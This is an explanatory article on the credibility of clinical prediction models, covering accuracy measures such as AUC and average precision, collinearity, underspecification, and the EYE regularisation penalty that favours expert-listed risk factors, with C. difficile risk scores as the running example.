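# Credibility of clinical prediction models: agreement with medical knowledge as a measure distinct from accuracy

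## Accuracy, interpretability and credibility: the basic ideas

A clinical prediction model is a formula that turns facts about a patient into the probability of a medical outcome. The outcome can be a disease the patient may already have or a future event, such as death within thirty days or an infection caught on the ward. Some models are simple enough to calculate at the bedside. Others, which a computer fits to the histories of past patients, use thousands of entries from an electronic health record.

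Developers mostly judge a model by how well its predictions match what happened to the patients. They can also check whether a doctor would recognise the facts that raise or lower the predicted risk as reasons for it. A model can predict well but rely on a billing code where a doctor would point to an antibiotic. In *Learning Credible Models*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018) gave the name "credible" to models that predict well for reasons a doctor would recognise.

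### A daily risk score

*Clostridioides difficile* (*C. difficile*) is a bacterium that causes diarrhoea in hospital patients. Its spores survive alcohol hand gel, and certain antibiotics make patients more likely to get infected. Hospitals can't take special precautions for everybody, so it helps to know who is most at risk. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (Tang, Shepard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the University of Michigan's hospital that calculated, every morning before rounds, each inpatient's chance of acquiring the infection during the rest of their stay.

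Each fact that goes into such a score is an input, for example whether the patient has had a high-risk antibiotic this week (1 for yes, 0 for no). Each input has a weight, a number that the computer sets during training. In logistic regression, the kind of model Tang and colleagues used, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where p is the predicted risk, the x's are the inputs, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant that fixes the risk of a patient whose inputs are all zero. Take b = −5, a weight of 1.2 for the antibiotic and 0.7 for an earlier hospital stay. A patient with neither has a predicted risk of 0.7%, and a patient with both has 4.3%. The weights are this model's reasons, and anyone can read them.

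### Two measures of accuracy, on six patients

Suppose the score has ranked six invented patients, and two of them later fall ill.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Later infected? | Infected / all patients, down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | yes | 1/1 |
| B | 22% | no | 1/2 |
| C | 15% | yes | 2/3 |
| D | 8% | no | 2/4 |
| E | 5% | no | 2/5 |
| F | 2% | no | 2/6 |

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The name comes from a graph that yields the same number. Two infected and four uninfected patients make eight pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient. The model ranks A above all four uninfected patients and C above all of them except B, so seven of these pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one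 scores 1.

If the hospital flags every patient from the top of the table down to some row, precision is the share of flagged patients who become infected, and recall (which doctors call sensitivity) is the share of infected patients who are flagged. The last column of the table gives the precision at each row. Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision values at the infected patients' rows, which here is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83.

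Two rankings can have the same AUC but different AP. The AUC is 6/8 whether the infected patients rank second and third or first and fourth, but AP is 0.58 for the first ranking and 0.75 for the second, because AP gives the most weight to the top of the list. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. Swapping two neighbouring patients who are in the wrong order raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which AP approximates, rises more when they are near the top.

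Infections are much rarer in hospitals than the two in six patients in this example. In the records that Wang and colleagues used, about 1 stay in 100 led to a *C. difficile* diagnosis. To get closer to this rate, we can replace each of the four uninfected patients with a hundred others who have nearly the same predicted risk. The AUC stays at 0.875 because A ranks above all 400 uninfected patients and C above 300 of them, so 700 of the 800 pairs are still ordered correctly. But a hundred patients like B now rank between A and C, so the hospital must flag 102 patients to catch both infections, 100 of them needlessly. Precision at C falls to 2%, and AP drops from 0.83 to 0.51.

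*Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives a simulated case of the same kind, with an AUC of 0.95 and an AP of 0.32. Results on real wards can be worse. In *Clostridioides difficile infection surveillance in intensive care units and oncology wards*, Ötleş, Balczewski and colleagues (2023) followed 2,044 admissions, 39 of which led to infection. Their model had a respectable AUC of 0.734, but at the threshold they chose, only 9 of the 235 admissions it flagged led to infection. That is a precision of 3.8%, about twice what random flagging would have achieved.

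AUC measures how well a model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't, and it does so at any prevalence. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, therefore reject some researchers' conclusion that AUC misleads when the outcome is rare. AP shifts with prevalence even when the separation stays the same, as it did with the hundred copies of B, so an AP of 0.2 may be poor in one hospital and excellent in another. McDermott and colleagues likewise found that AP is not generally better than AUC for rare outcomes. AP suits a hospital with few nurses to spare, where mistakes at the top of the list matter most.

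Neither measure shows whether the predicted percentages are right. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves the ranking measures unchanged. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) add in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that AUC ignores how much worse it may be to miss a case than to raise a false alarm. Both measures also leave a gap for credibility, because they are calculated only from the predicted risks and the outcomes and don't use the model's weights.

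### Two inputs that carry the same information

That gap would matter little if only one set of weights could produce good predictions. Usually there are many.

Suppose the record holds two inputs. The first is whether the patient has had a high-risk antibiotic. This is a known factor, meaning an input that experts or the medical literature identify as relevant to the outcome. The systematic review *Diagnostic prediction models to identify patients at risk for healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile* found such antibiotics among the most frequent predictors in 12 models, along with advanced age, earlier hospital stays and earlier *C. difficile* infection. The second input is a billing entry that the pharmacy's software creates when the pharmacy dispenses the drug. The two inputs have the same value in 99 patients out of 100. Statisticians call such strong correlation among inputs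 collinearity. It lets different sets of weights give nearly the same predictions. Here are four models, all with b = −5.

| Model | Weight on antibiotic | Weight on billing entry | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic model | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Billing model | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Split model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Opposed model | 3.2 | −2.0 | 5.2 | 14.24 |

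When the two inputs agree, the predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights, which is 1.2 in every row. All four models give 0.7% to a patient with neither the drug nor the bill, and 2.2% to a patient with both. The predictions differ only for the rare patient who received the antibiotic but has no bill for it. The antibiotic model gives that patient 2.2%, and the billing model gives 0.7%. The four AUCs would therefore be almost the same. But a doctor would infer from the billing model that the bill causes diarrhoea, and from the opposed model that it prevents diarrhoea.

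Developers usually constrain the weights by adding a regularisation penalty to the training objective, a term that is larger for some patterns of weights than for others. LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero and leaves a short list of inputs. Ridge penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks all the weights but keeps every input, and spreads weight across correlated inputs.

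Both penalties are large for the opposed model. The ridge penalty is smallest for the split model, whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. The LASSO penalty is the same for all three models other than the opposed one, so the weight will go to whichever input happens to fit the training data slightly better, which may well be the billing entry. Neither penalty depends on which input a doctor would recognise.

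Simulations show that LASSO's choice among correlated predictors can be unstable with little effect on its accuracy. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* tested LASSO on four predictors with pairwise correlations of 0.8 and concluded that it can pick a subset of them at random. Its median AUC was only slightly lower than ridge's, at 0.868 against 0.872. *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings* compared eight methods for predicting complications of radiotherapy. Collinearity made little or no difference to predictive performance, but it made the choice of predictors less stable for methods that select strongly, including LASSO. Studies of large collections of health records commonly use LASSO because it selects inputs and predicts well, according to *Comparing penalization methods for linear models on large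 observational health data*.

### Underspecification

Collinearity between two inputs is the simplest case of a wider problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on other data. The model a developer gets can depend on a detail as trivial as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights.

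D'Amour and colleagues studied, among other cases, a neural network that predicts acute kidney injury, a common complication of hospital stays, from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions, using three types of network unit and five random seeds for each. On ordinary test data the versions performed almost equally well, scoring between 34.59 and 36.61 on a precision-recall measure adjusted for prevalence. The researchers then altered the test records by shifting the time of day of every entry and deleting blood tests with no direct bearing on kidney injury. The timing of tests depends largely on ward routine, although the researchers acknowledge that kidney function does vary over the day, so predictions based on physiology should have changed little. Instead, performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed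 only in their seed were affected to very different degrees, and most of the decisions that changed in one concerned different patients or times from those that changed in the other. A model trained without any time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test data, so the network could have predicted well there without using the time of day.

Models with equal scores can also disagree about a single patient's risk. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted several models to data from 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Three of the models had an AUC of 0.84, but for one patient they predicted risks of 2.8%, 1.2% and 1.1%. With the researchers' threshold of 2%, only the first model would classify that patient as positive. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics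 for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained each of their models 100 times on fresh samples of 500 simulated patients. For people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, a two-layer neural network's predictions typically ranged over 49 percentage points, compared with 26 for a logistic regression with about the same overall performance. Credibility concerns the reasons for predictions, but Miller and Blume note that explanations extracted from such networks can also be unstable, so an explanation may reflect one arbitrary training run.

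### Accurate, interpretable, credible

The billing model shows how accuracy, interpretability and credibility differ. It is accurate because its predictions are about as good as anyone could get from these inputs. It is interpretable because a person can read its reasons. Researchers often equate interpretability in linear models with having few non-zero weights, and the billing model has only one. But Wang and colleagues note that "interpretability does not imply credibility", and the billing model is not credible because a doctor would not accept its reasons.

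By their informal definition, a model is credible if it is interpretable, with reasons that agree at least in part with well-established knowledge, and if it predicts no worse than the alternatives. Agreement is only the first of these two conditions. A score built only on age and antibiotics would have full agreement, but it would not be credible if it missed half the patients that a larger model catches. The words "at least in part" allow for predictors that nobody had thought of, without which there would be little point in learning from data. Evidence also takes priority over agreement, so a credible model leaves out an expert's favourite factor if it turns out to predict nothing.

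Wang and colleagues acknowledge that credibility is subjective. Their formal version applies only to linear models and depends on a list of known factors that someone has to compile. Regulators use "credibility" differently, to mean evidence-based trust in a model for a stated use, whether or not the model's reasoning agrees with medical knowledge.

### What Wyatt and Altman asked for

The worry that doctors will not believe a good model is much older than this definition. In the commentary *Prognostic models*, Wyatt and Altman (1995) observed that researchers published hundreds of prognostic models a year, but few ever informed difficult decisions on the wards. They thought the main causes were the models' lack of clinical credibility and the lack of evidence that they could support decisions about care. Wyatt and Altman were judging from experience and reported no survey of doctors who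 had rejected a model. They also accepted that some of the reluctance may have been healthy scepticism.

They listed five things that a model needs before doctors will believe in it:

- Its developers should have tested all clinically relevant data for inclusion. Leaving smoking out of the candidates for a heart-attack model would be foolish.
- Doctors should be able to get the data reliably, cheaply and in time to act.
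- It should avoid arbitrary cut-offs, since a melanoma 3.9 mm thick is hardly different from one of 4 mm.
- Its structure should be apparent and its predictions should make sense to the doctors who rely on them. Part of the argument was legal: only then would a court treat the doctor as a "learned intermediary" in a negligence case. Wyatt and Altman thought this made neural networks less suitable.
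- The prediction should be simple to calculate. They expected a printed decision tree to see more use than a computer program.

Only the demand that predictions make sense comes close to requiring agreement with known factors, and it concerns the doctor's impression more than the weights. The first demand requires only that developers test an input for inclusion, not that they give it weight. They would still meet it if LASSO considered smoking history but discarded it for a correlated input that fit slightly better. The fifth demand is much less important now that software reads the record by itself. Wang and colleagues' *C. difficile* models started from 4,739 inputs, far too many for a printed tree, but that number has no bearing on whether a specialist would name the inputs with the largest weights.

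Wyatt and Altman also kept accuracy separate from credibility, whereas Wang and colleagues include it. In the 1995 scheme, accuracy is a separate requirement, as are generality (the model works on patients from another time and place) and effectiveness (giving doctors the predictions changes care or outcomes, preferably in a controlled trial). The Michigan infection score shows how much accuracy and effectiveness can differ. Tang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.822 and an alert threshold at which they expected to catch 31% of infections, with a precision five times the base rate. In the year after the hospital switched the alerts on, prescriptions of several risky antibiotics fell, but infections fell only from 5.76 to 5.65 per 10,000 patient-days. Of the 17 doctors and other practitioners the team interviewed, 6 said they tended to ignore the alerts and 10 could not recall their content.

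## A formal definition and the penalty built to satisfy it

Wyatt and Altman wanted predictions to make sense to doctors, but they gave no test that a developer could run. Wang and colleagues proposed one for linear models, in which each input has a single weight. Experts list the inputs that are known factors, and the developer checks whether the model's weight is on those inputs or on the others.

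### The two conditions

Inputs in a medical record often come in groups that rise and fall together, as the antibiotic and its billing entry do. By the 2018 definition, a linear model is credible if it meets two conditions:

- The structure constraint: within a group of correlated inputs that are relevant to the outcome, the weights are dense on the known factors (they differ from zero) and sparse on the other inputs (most of them are exactly zero).
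- The performance constraint: the model performs about as well as linear models trained with other regularisation penalties.

Of the four models that divided a weight between the antibiotic and the billing entry, only the antibiotic model meets the structure constraint. The billing model has no weight on the antibiotic, which is the known factor, and the split and opposed models both have weight on the billing entry.

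Suppose the record also includes the number of days on antibiotics, and the experts listed that too. "Dense" means that both known factors should get weight, even though a model with only one of them might predict just as well. If a group contains no known factor, its weights should be sparse, ideally with a single input representing the whole group.

The structure constraint applies only to "relevant" factors, which protects the model when the list includes factors that turn out to have nothing to do with the outcome.

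The definition of credibility includes accuracy, so a clearly less accurate model would not count as credible. It would therefore be circular to report that credible models are as accurate as their rivals. An experiment can test whether agreement with medical knowledge reduces accuracy, but this requires a measure of agreement that does not depend on the models' predictions. Only the structure constraint provides one.

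"About as well" is also a fairly easy standard to meet. Wang and colleagues take it to mean no statistically significant difference in AUC from the best linear model produced by another penalty. With a small test set, even a sizeable loss of accuracy can fail to reach significance. A model can also meet the standard when a neural network is more accurate, because the comparison covers only linear models. The structure constraint is partly undefined, since the definition doesn't specify how strongly inputs must correlate to form a group.

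### Mixing ridge and LASSO

To train a penalised model, the computer looks for the weights that minimise

loss + nλ × penalty

where the loss measures how badly the predictions fit the training data, n is the number of training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The structure constraint calls for dense weights on known factors, which ridge produces, and sparse weights elsewhere, which LASSO produces. So the obvious plan is to apply ridge to the known factors and LASSO to everything else.

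Let K² be the sum of the squared weights on known factors, and U the sum of the absolute weights on unlisted inputs. Wang and colleagues call the mixture the naive penalty. In its evenly balanced form it is

0.5K² + U

Suppose the billing entry is an exact copy of the antibiotic input. Predictions then depend only on the sum of the two weights, so the best way to divide a given sum is the one with the lowest penalty. If the sum is 1, that division puts all of it on the antibiotic. If the sum is 3, it puts 1 on the antibiotic and 2 on the billing entry.

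This happens because the square of a number grows faster the larger the number is. When the antibiotic already has weight w, adding a little more raises the penalty by w per unit, while adding weight to the billing entry always raises it by 1 per unit. Once the antibiotic's weight reaches 1, putting any further weight on the billing entry gives a smaller penalty. The antibiotic therefore never gets a weight above 1, however strong its effect is. The naive penalty fails worst for the strongest predictors, which are the ones a doctor is most likely to look at.

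A developer could favour the known factors more strongly by raising β in the general form of the penalty, (1 − β)K² + 2βU, where β is between 0 and 1. The known factor's weight stops growing at β/(1 − β), which is 1 for β = 0.5 and 4 for β = 0.8. But the developer doesn't know in advance how large the weights will be, and they grow as λ gets smaller. Setting β very close to 1 leaves the known factors almost unpenalised, which favours the experts' list whether or not the data support it.

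### The EYE penalty

The naive penalty goes wrong because the division of weight that minimizes it depends on the size of the weights. To remove that dependence, Wang and colleagues took a single level curve of the naive penalty and resized it.

Draw a graph with the antibiotic's weight k on the horizontal axis and the billing entry's weight u on the vertical axis. All pairs of positive weights with the same naive cost lie on a curve. Wang and colleagues chose the curve that meets the horizontal axis at a slope of −1, which is also the slope of any line along which the total k + u stays the same. For the evenly balanced penalty this curve is

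k² + 2u = 1

and it meets the axis at k = 1, u = 0. The new cost of any pair of weights is the factor t by which one has to enlarge the curve until it passes through that pair:

(k/t)² + 2(u/t) = 1

Multiplying by t² gives t² − 2ut − k² = 0, and the positive solution is t = u + √(u² + k²). With many inputs, U replaces u and K² replaces k²:

EYE = U + √(U² + K²)

EYE stands for "expert yielded estimates". The following comparison gives the value of each of the three penalties for different divisions of a total weight of 1 and of 3.

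| Weight on known factor | Weight on unlisted copy | LASSO | Naive | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 1.207 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 4.236 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The LASSO penalty is the same however a given total weight is divided between the factors. The EYE penalty is lowest when all the weight is on the known factor. This holds whatever the total, because tripling all the weights triples the penalty. For the four models with the antibiotic and the bill, the EYE penalty is 1.2 for the antibiotic model, 1.45 for the split model, 2.4 for the billing model and 5.77 for the opposed model.

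The data can still outweigh the experts' list. The billing model's EYE penalty is 1.2 higher than the antibiotic model's, so the billing model comes out ahead if its average loss per patient is lower by more than 1.2λ. When λ is small, EYE does little more than decide between inputs that predict about equally well. Raising λ gives more weight to what the experts believe.

Wang and colleagues could have favoured the known factors more heavily, since any slope between −1 and 0 at the axis would still have put all the weight on the known factor when the other input is an exact copy. They kept −1 because a shallower slope would mean assuming that known factors matter much more than other inputs, and they wanted to keep that assumption as weak as possible.

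The formula still strongly favours known factors in models that rely mostly on unlisted inputs. Adding a little weight to an unlisted input raises EYE by 1 + U/√(U² + K²) per unit, which is between 1 and 2. Adding a little to a known factor whose weight is already w raises EYE by w/√(U² + K²) per unit, which is never more than 1. If U = 10 and K = 2, for example, the increase is about 1.98 per unit for an unlisted input and 0.10 for a known factor that already has a weight of 1.

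The researchers compared the two penalties on a toy problem. They drew 100 random numbers, entered each one twice as two identical inputs, and marked one of the inputs as known. The task was to predict whether the number was above zero. *Using Expert Interpretation and Reasoning to Guide Model Selection in Machine Learning* (Wang, 2022), a doctoral thesis by the first author of the 2018 paper, reports the logarithm of the ratio of the known input's weight to the other input's weight, so a positive value means more weight on the known input. With the naive penalty at β = 0.6, this value was 1.83 at the largest λ but −1.55 at a λ twenty times smaller. At β = 0.8 it also turned negative, though only slightly. With EYE it stayed positive throughout, falling from 14.54 at the largest λ to 0.11 at the smallest, where the two weights were almost equal.

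The naive penalty stayed positive throughout only with β = 1, which leaves the known factor unpenalised. Wang and colleagues argue that such a large β harms accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0.88 in one setting with β = 1, but never went below 0.96 with EYE. This evidence is thin because the problem has only 100 data points, and with β = 0.8 accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.97 when λ was halved, which looks at least partly like noise.

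### What the proofs cover

EYE is a norm, a measure of size like the length of a vector, and every norm is convex. With a convex loss such as that of logistic regression, the training objective therefore has no false minimum where the computer could get stuck. Wang and colleagues also prove that, whatever the loss function, changing β only rescales the penalty. Adjusting λ has the same effect, so the developer has one number to tune instead of two. If the experts list no inputs, EYE becomes 2U, which is LASSO with λ doubled. If they list every input, only K remains, the square root of ridge's sum of squares.

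They prove the remaining properties for least squares regression, which predicts a quantity such as days in hospital by minimising the squared errors. Clinical risk models mostly use logistic regression, so it matters which of these results also hold for it.

The proof of sparsity assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale. An unlisted input then gets a weight of exactly zero if its unpenalised weight is below a threshold between nλ and 2nλ. EYE divides a known factor's unpenalised weight by a number greater than 1, which shrinks it but never brings it to zero. So a factor that experts listed by mistake keeps a small weight, although Wang and colleagues write that a credible model discards such factors.

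The result is stronger for inputs that are exact copies of each other. If one copy is a known factor and the other is unlisted, the unlisted one gets a weight of exactly zero. Moving all its weight onto the known factor leaves the predictions, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The first term of EYE falls by the amount moved and the square root rises by less, so the sum of loss and penalty falls. This argument depends only on the predictions staying the same, so it also works for logistic regression. EYE should therefore have put zero weight on the unlisted copy in the toy problem at every λ. The weights were nearly equal at the smallest λ probably because the training algorithm stopped before it reached the exact minimum.

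Two known factors that are exact copies get equal weights, because a sum of squares is smallest when its parts are equal. Two unlisted copies get the weights LASSO would give them. The definition asks for sparse weights here too, but the LASSO penalty is the same however the weight is divided between exact copies, so it doesn't guarantee that one of the two weights will be zero.

Real inputs are seldom exact copies. For known factors with a correlation of ρ and weights of the same sign, Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between the weights, relative to the overall size of the weights, is at most

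√(2(1 − ρ)) × ‖y‖ / (nλ)

where ‖y‖ measures the size of the outcomes in the training data. With the other quantities unchanged, this limit is less than a third as large at a correlation of 0.95 as at 0.5, and it vanishes at 1. The more alike two known factors are, the more alike their weights must be.

The theorem also covers a known factor paired with an unlisted input, but the limit it sets there is so loose that any weights would satisfy it. The antibiotic and its billing entry differ in 1 patient out of 100, so they have no useful guarantee. Wang and colleagues call the model "provably credible in the least squares regression setting", but their proof concerns the structure constraint, mostly for exact copies, and does not cover the performance constraint. They also say they have not shown that EYE is the best penalty.

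### Scoring the pattern of weights

For imperfect correlations, the researchers used simulated data, in which they knew the groups and the true effects. They needed to quantify how well a model's weights match the structure constraint.

They started by turning the weights in each group into shares. They took absolute values and divided by their sum, so that weights of 0.6 and 0.6 become 50% and 50%. The experts' list gives a second set of shares, in which the known factors divide 100% equally and the unlisted inputs get nothing. The score is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of shares are. If p stands for the model's shares and q for the list's, the score for the group is

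½ × sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ) × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. For a relevant group with no known factor, the comparison is with the nearest pattern that puts all the weight on one input.

The logarithm is infinite if one share is zero and the other is not, so in practice a small number has to replace zero. If that number is 1%, the list's shares are 99% for the antibiotic and 1% for the bill, and the four models score as follows.

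| Model | Share on antibiotic | Share on billing entry | Symmetric KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic model | 99% | 1% | 0 |
| Opposed model | 62% | 38% | 0.77 |
| Split model | 50% | 50% | 1.13 |
| Billing model | 1% | 99% | 4.50 |

A stand-in smaller than 1% would raise the scores of the last three models. Scores can therefore be compared between methods in the same experiment, but a single score means little on its own.

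The opposed model scores better here than the split model because taking absolute values removed the minus sign from its weight on the bill. As Wang and colleagues point out, the score also does not depend on the overall size of the weights, so a group whose weights are all close to zero can still score perfectly.

The measure requires knowing which inputs form a group. Nobody knows this for certain in real records, so for their patient data the researchers ranked the inputs by absolute weight and calculated the average precision (AP) of that ranking instead.

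### The simulations

Wang and colleagues compared EYE with five other penalties. LASSO and elastic net, a mixture of LASSO and ridge, do not use the experts' list. Weighted LASSO and weighted ridge use it by penalising unlisted inputs up to three times as heavily as known factors. OWL (ordered weighted LASSO) penalises weights according to their rank by size, and one of the two versions tested used the number of known factors but not their identity. For each penalty, the researchers removed the settings that performed significantly worse than the best one, then kept the sparsest remaining model. The AUCs did not differ significantly in any of the simulations.

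The first of these comparisons varied the correlation between inputs. The researchers created ten groups of 30 inputs and listed 15 in each group as known factors. The correlation within a group rose from 0 in the first group to 0.9 in the last, in steps of 0.1. EYE had the lowest divergence from the list, most clearly in the strongly correlated groups. LASSO, which ignores the list, diverged more from it as the correlation rose. Weighted LASSO and weighted ridge improved as the correlation rose, but weighted LASSO left out some known factors and weighted ridge kept weight on unlisted inputs.

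Another simulation used eleven groups, each with ten identical inputs, and raised the number of known factors by one per group, from zero to ten. In the group without known factors, EYE, LASSO and weighted LASSO did equally well, as expected, because EYE reduces to LASSO there. EYE did best in the other groups. LASSO did worst overall because it gave sparse weights even to groups in which most or all of the inputs were known factors.

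In both simulations, the inputs the experts listed did matter. To allow for mistakes, Wang and colleagues generated data sets with about ten groups of about 20 inputs, with a correlation of 0.95 inside each group. They drew each group's total effect at random from a bell curve centred on zero, and tossed a coin to decide whether each input was on the list. They then simulated 5,000 cases, trained the models, and repeated the procedure 100 times. The averages were as follows.

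| Penalty | Uses the experts' list? | Summed divergence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | yes | 0.442 | 0.900 |
| Weighted LASSO | yes | 0.929 | 0.898 |
| Weighted ridge | yes | 1.441 | 0.899 |
| LASSO | no | 2.483 | 0.898 |
| Elastic net | no | 2.673 | 0.893 |
| OWL | its length at most | 3.125 | 0.900 |

Much of the large gap between EYE and LASSO was inevitable, because the divergence measures closeness to the experts' list, which was used in training EYE but not LASSO. Weighted LASSO is a fairer comparison because its training used the same information, and its divergence was still about twice that of EYE. The standard deviations were 0.128 for EYE and 0.147 for weighted LASSO, so the difference is not due to a few unusual runs. It supports EYE's particular formula, at least over weighted penalties with a ratio of no more than three to one.

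The AUCs show that with inputs this strongly correlated, a model can match the list far more closely with no visible loss of accuracy. This underspecification is helpful here because it allows a choice among equally accurate models.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that EYE can recover from experts' mistakes, but the simulation is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The simulated experts could list inputs from a group with almost no effect, because the list was independent of how much each group mattered. But with effects drawn from that bell curve, only about 8% of groups have a total effect smaller than 0.1 in either direction. The experts were also never wrong about which inputs mattered within a group, because the researchers assigned the group's whole effect to the listed inputs. If the group's effect was 3 and two of its three inputs were on the list, those two had true weights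 of 1.5 each and the third had zero.

The second kind of mistake is the main concern with EYE. An expert may list an input that is only correlated with the true cause and omit the cause itself. EYE would then shift weight from the cause to the correlated input, and with a correlation of 0.95, the AUC would barely change. Wang and colleagues ran a harsher test on patient records, using a randomly shuffled list.

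Simulations also can't show that real inputs fall into groups with equal correlations inside each group and none between groups. They can't show whether a doctor would find a model with a divergence of 0.442 any more convincing than one with a divergence of 0.929.

### Direction, degree and where the list comes from

The definition ignores whether a weight is positive or negative. If the antibiotic model had a weight of −1.2 instead of 1.2, antibiotics would appear to protect patients from *C. difficile*. The model would still meet the structure constraint, because the known factor's weight is non-zero and the bill's weight is zero. Its divergence would still be zero and its EYE penalty would still be 1.2.

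The performance constraint would normally rule this model out, because reversing a strong effect makes the predictions much worse. It is less likely to exclude a model that reverses a weaker one. A record may contain dozens of overlapping known factors, and one of them can get the wrong sign while the others compensate. The AUC would barely change, and a measure based on absolute weights would still count the factor as agreeing with medical knowledge.

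Wang and colleagues write that credible linear models satisfy monotonicity constraints. They do in the sense that the predicted risk moves in only one direction as an input rises, but the definition doesn't require that direction to match medical knowledge. To add that requirement, experts would have to mark each known factor as raising or lowering the risk, and the training procedure would have to forbid weights of the opposite sign. Wang names monotonicity as a possible extension in the 2022 thesis, which also adapts EYE to neural networks for images.

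The list also gives an established risk factor the same mark as one suggested by a single small study. Wang proposes replacing the yes-or-no marks with fractions that record how confident the experts are. EYE can accept fractions, and the 2018 paper shows that marking two inputs as half-known gives a penalty shaped much like the elastic net penalty.

In *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection* (Alexander and Mortveit, 2026), each expert states a probability that an input belongs in the model, with 0.5 meaning no opinion. The method combines these into the probability that a majority of the experts would vote for the input, treating their votes as independent. For example, three experts who state 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a combined probability of 0.85. The method then searches for the best set of inputs up to a maximum number. Each input included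 changes the objective by −log(e / (1 − e)), where e is its combined probability. This is a bonus of 1.73 at 0.85 and a penalty of 1.73 at 0.15, and there is no change at 0.5.

The bonus depends only on whether an input is in the model, not on the size of its weight, so it avoids the naive penalty's scale problem. It also stays the same as the number of patients grows, while the part of the objective that measures fit gets larger, so with enough data, the data outweigh the experts' opinions. However, if two of three experts state a probability of 1, the combined probability is 1 and the method forces the input into the model regardless of how much data there is, although the data may still give it a weight near zero. Alexander and Mortveit derive the method for least squares regression and have yet to publish results on simulated or real data.

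All of these methods take up experts' time, which Wang lists as a limitation. Wang suggests searching the medical literature by computer for candidate factors and having experts correct the results. Other researchers have used a language model to set the weights. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) describes one such method, LLM-Lasso, in which a language model rates the importance of each input from its description and the ratings adjust the LASSO penalty. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the prediction model on held-out parts of the training data, determines how much the ratings count. But its results vary with how the data are divided, and according to the paper, this can make the final model too dependent on the language model's ratings.

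## Ways to measure agreement with medical knowledge

The EYE penalty and the divergence score both treat medical knowledge as a list of inputs. *Medical-informed machine learning* (Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna, 2024) describes several other forms, including graphs of how conditions cause one another, rules from clinical guidelines, formulas, and thresholds that separate normal test results from high ones. Anyone who measures agreement has to pick one of these forms and compare it with part of the model.

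| Measure | What counts as knowledge | Part of the model compared with it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-ranking AP | A list of known factors | Order of the inputs by absolute weight | Effects in the wrong direction |
| Direction | Whether each factor should raise or lower the risk | Sign or slope of each effect | Reliance on inputs nobody listed |
| Attribution | Evidence that experts marked in each case | Estimated contribution of each input to a prediction | Errors in the estimates |
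| Protocol agreement | Guideline rules | Decisions, or simple rules that imitate them | Patients outside the rules |
| Ratings | Whatever the rater knows | A written explanation | Whether the prediction is right |

### Feature-ranking AP

Wang and colleagues used this measure for patient records, where they could not use the divergence score. They sorted the inputs by absolute weight, calculated the share of known factors among the top n inputs for every n, and summarised these shares as an average precision. Here is the calculation for an invented model with five inputs.

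| Rank | Input | Weight | Known factor? | Known factors / all inputs, down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-risk antibiotic | 1.4 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | Billing entry | 0.9 | no | 1/2 |
| 3 | Age over 65 | −0.6 | yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | Ward code | 0.3 | no | 2/4 |
| 5 | Day of admission | 0.1 | no | 2/5 |

The feature-ranking AP is the mean of the fractions in the known factors' rows, (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.833.

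The hits in this calculation are inputs on the experts' list, so it uses no patient outcomes. It is easy to confuse with average precision over patients, which measures accuracy by counting people who fell ill as hits, because the formula is the same and Wang and colleagues call the result simply "AP". The score expected by chance depends on the set of inputs. A random order of these five inputs would score 0.59 on average, compared with about 0.06 in the *C. difficile* records, where 264 of the 4,739 inputs were known factors.

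A score of 1 means that every known factor has a larger absolute weight than every unlisted input. The easiest way to reach this score is to delete the unlisted inputs. Wang and colleagues trained a model on only the 264 known factors. Its feature-ranking AP was 1 by construction, but its AUC was 0.598, compared with 0.760 for LASSO with all the inputs.

Like the divergence score, feature-ranking AP ignores signs, so the negative weight on age does not lower the score of the model in the table. It also ignores how far apart the weights are, so the score is the same whether the antibiotic's weight is slightly larger than the billing entry's or ten times as large. The order also depends on the units. The weight for age in decades is ten times the weight for age in years, so the developer has to put all the inputs on a common scale before ranking them.

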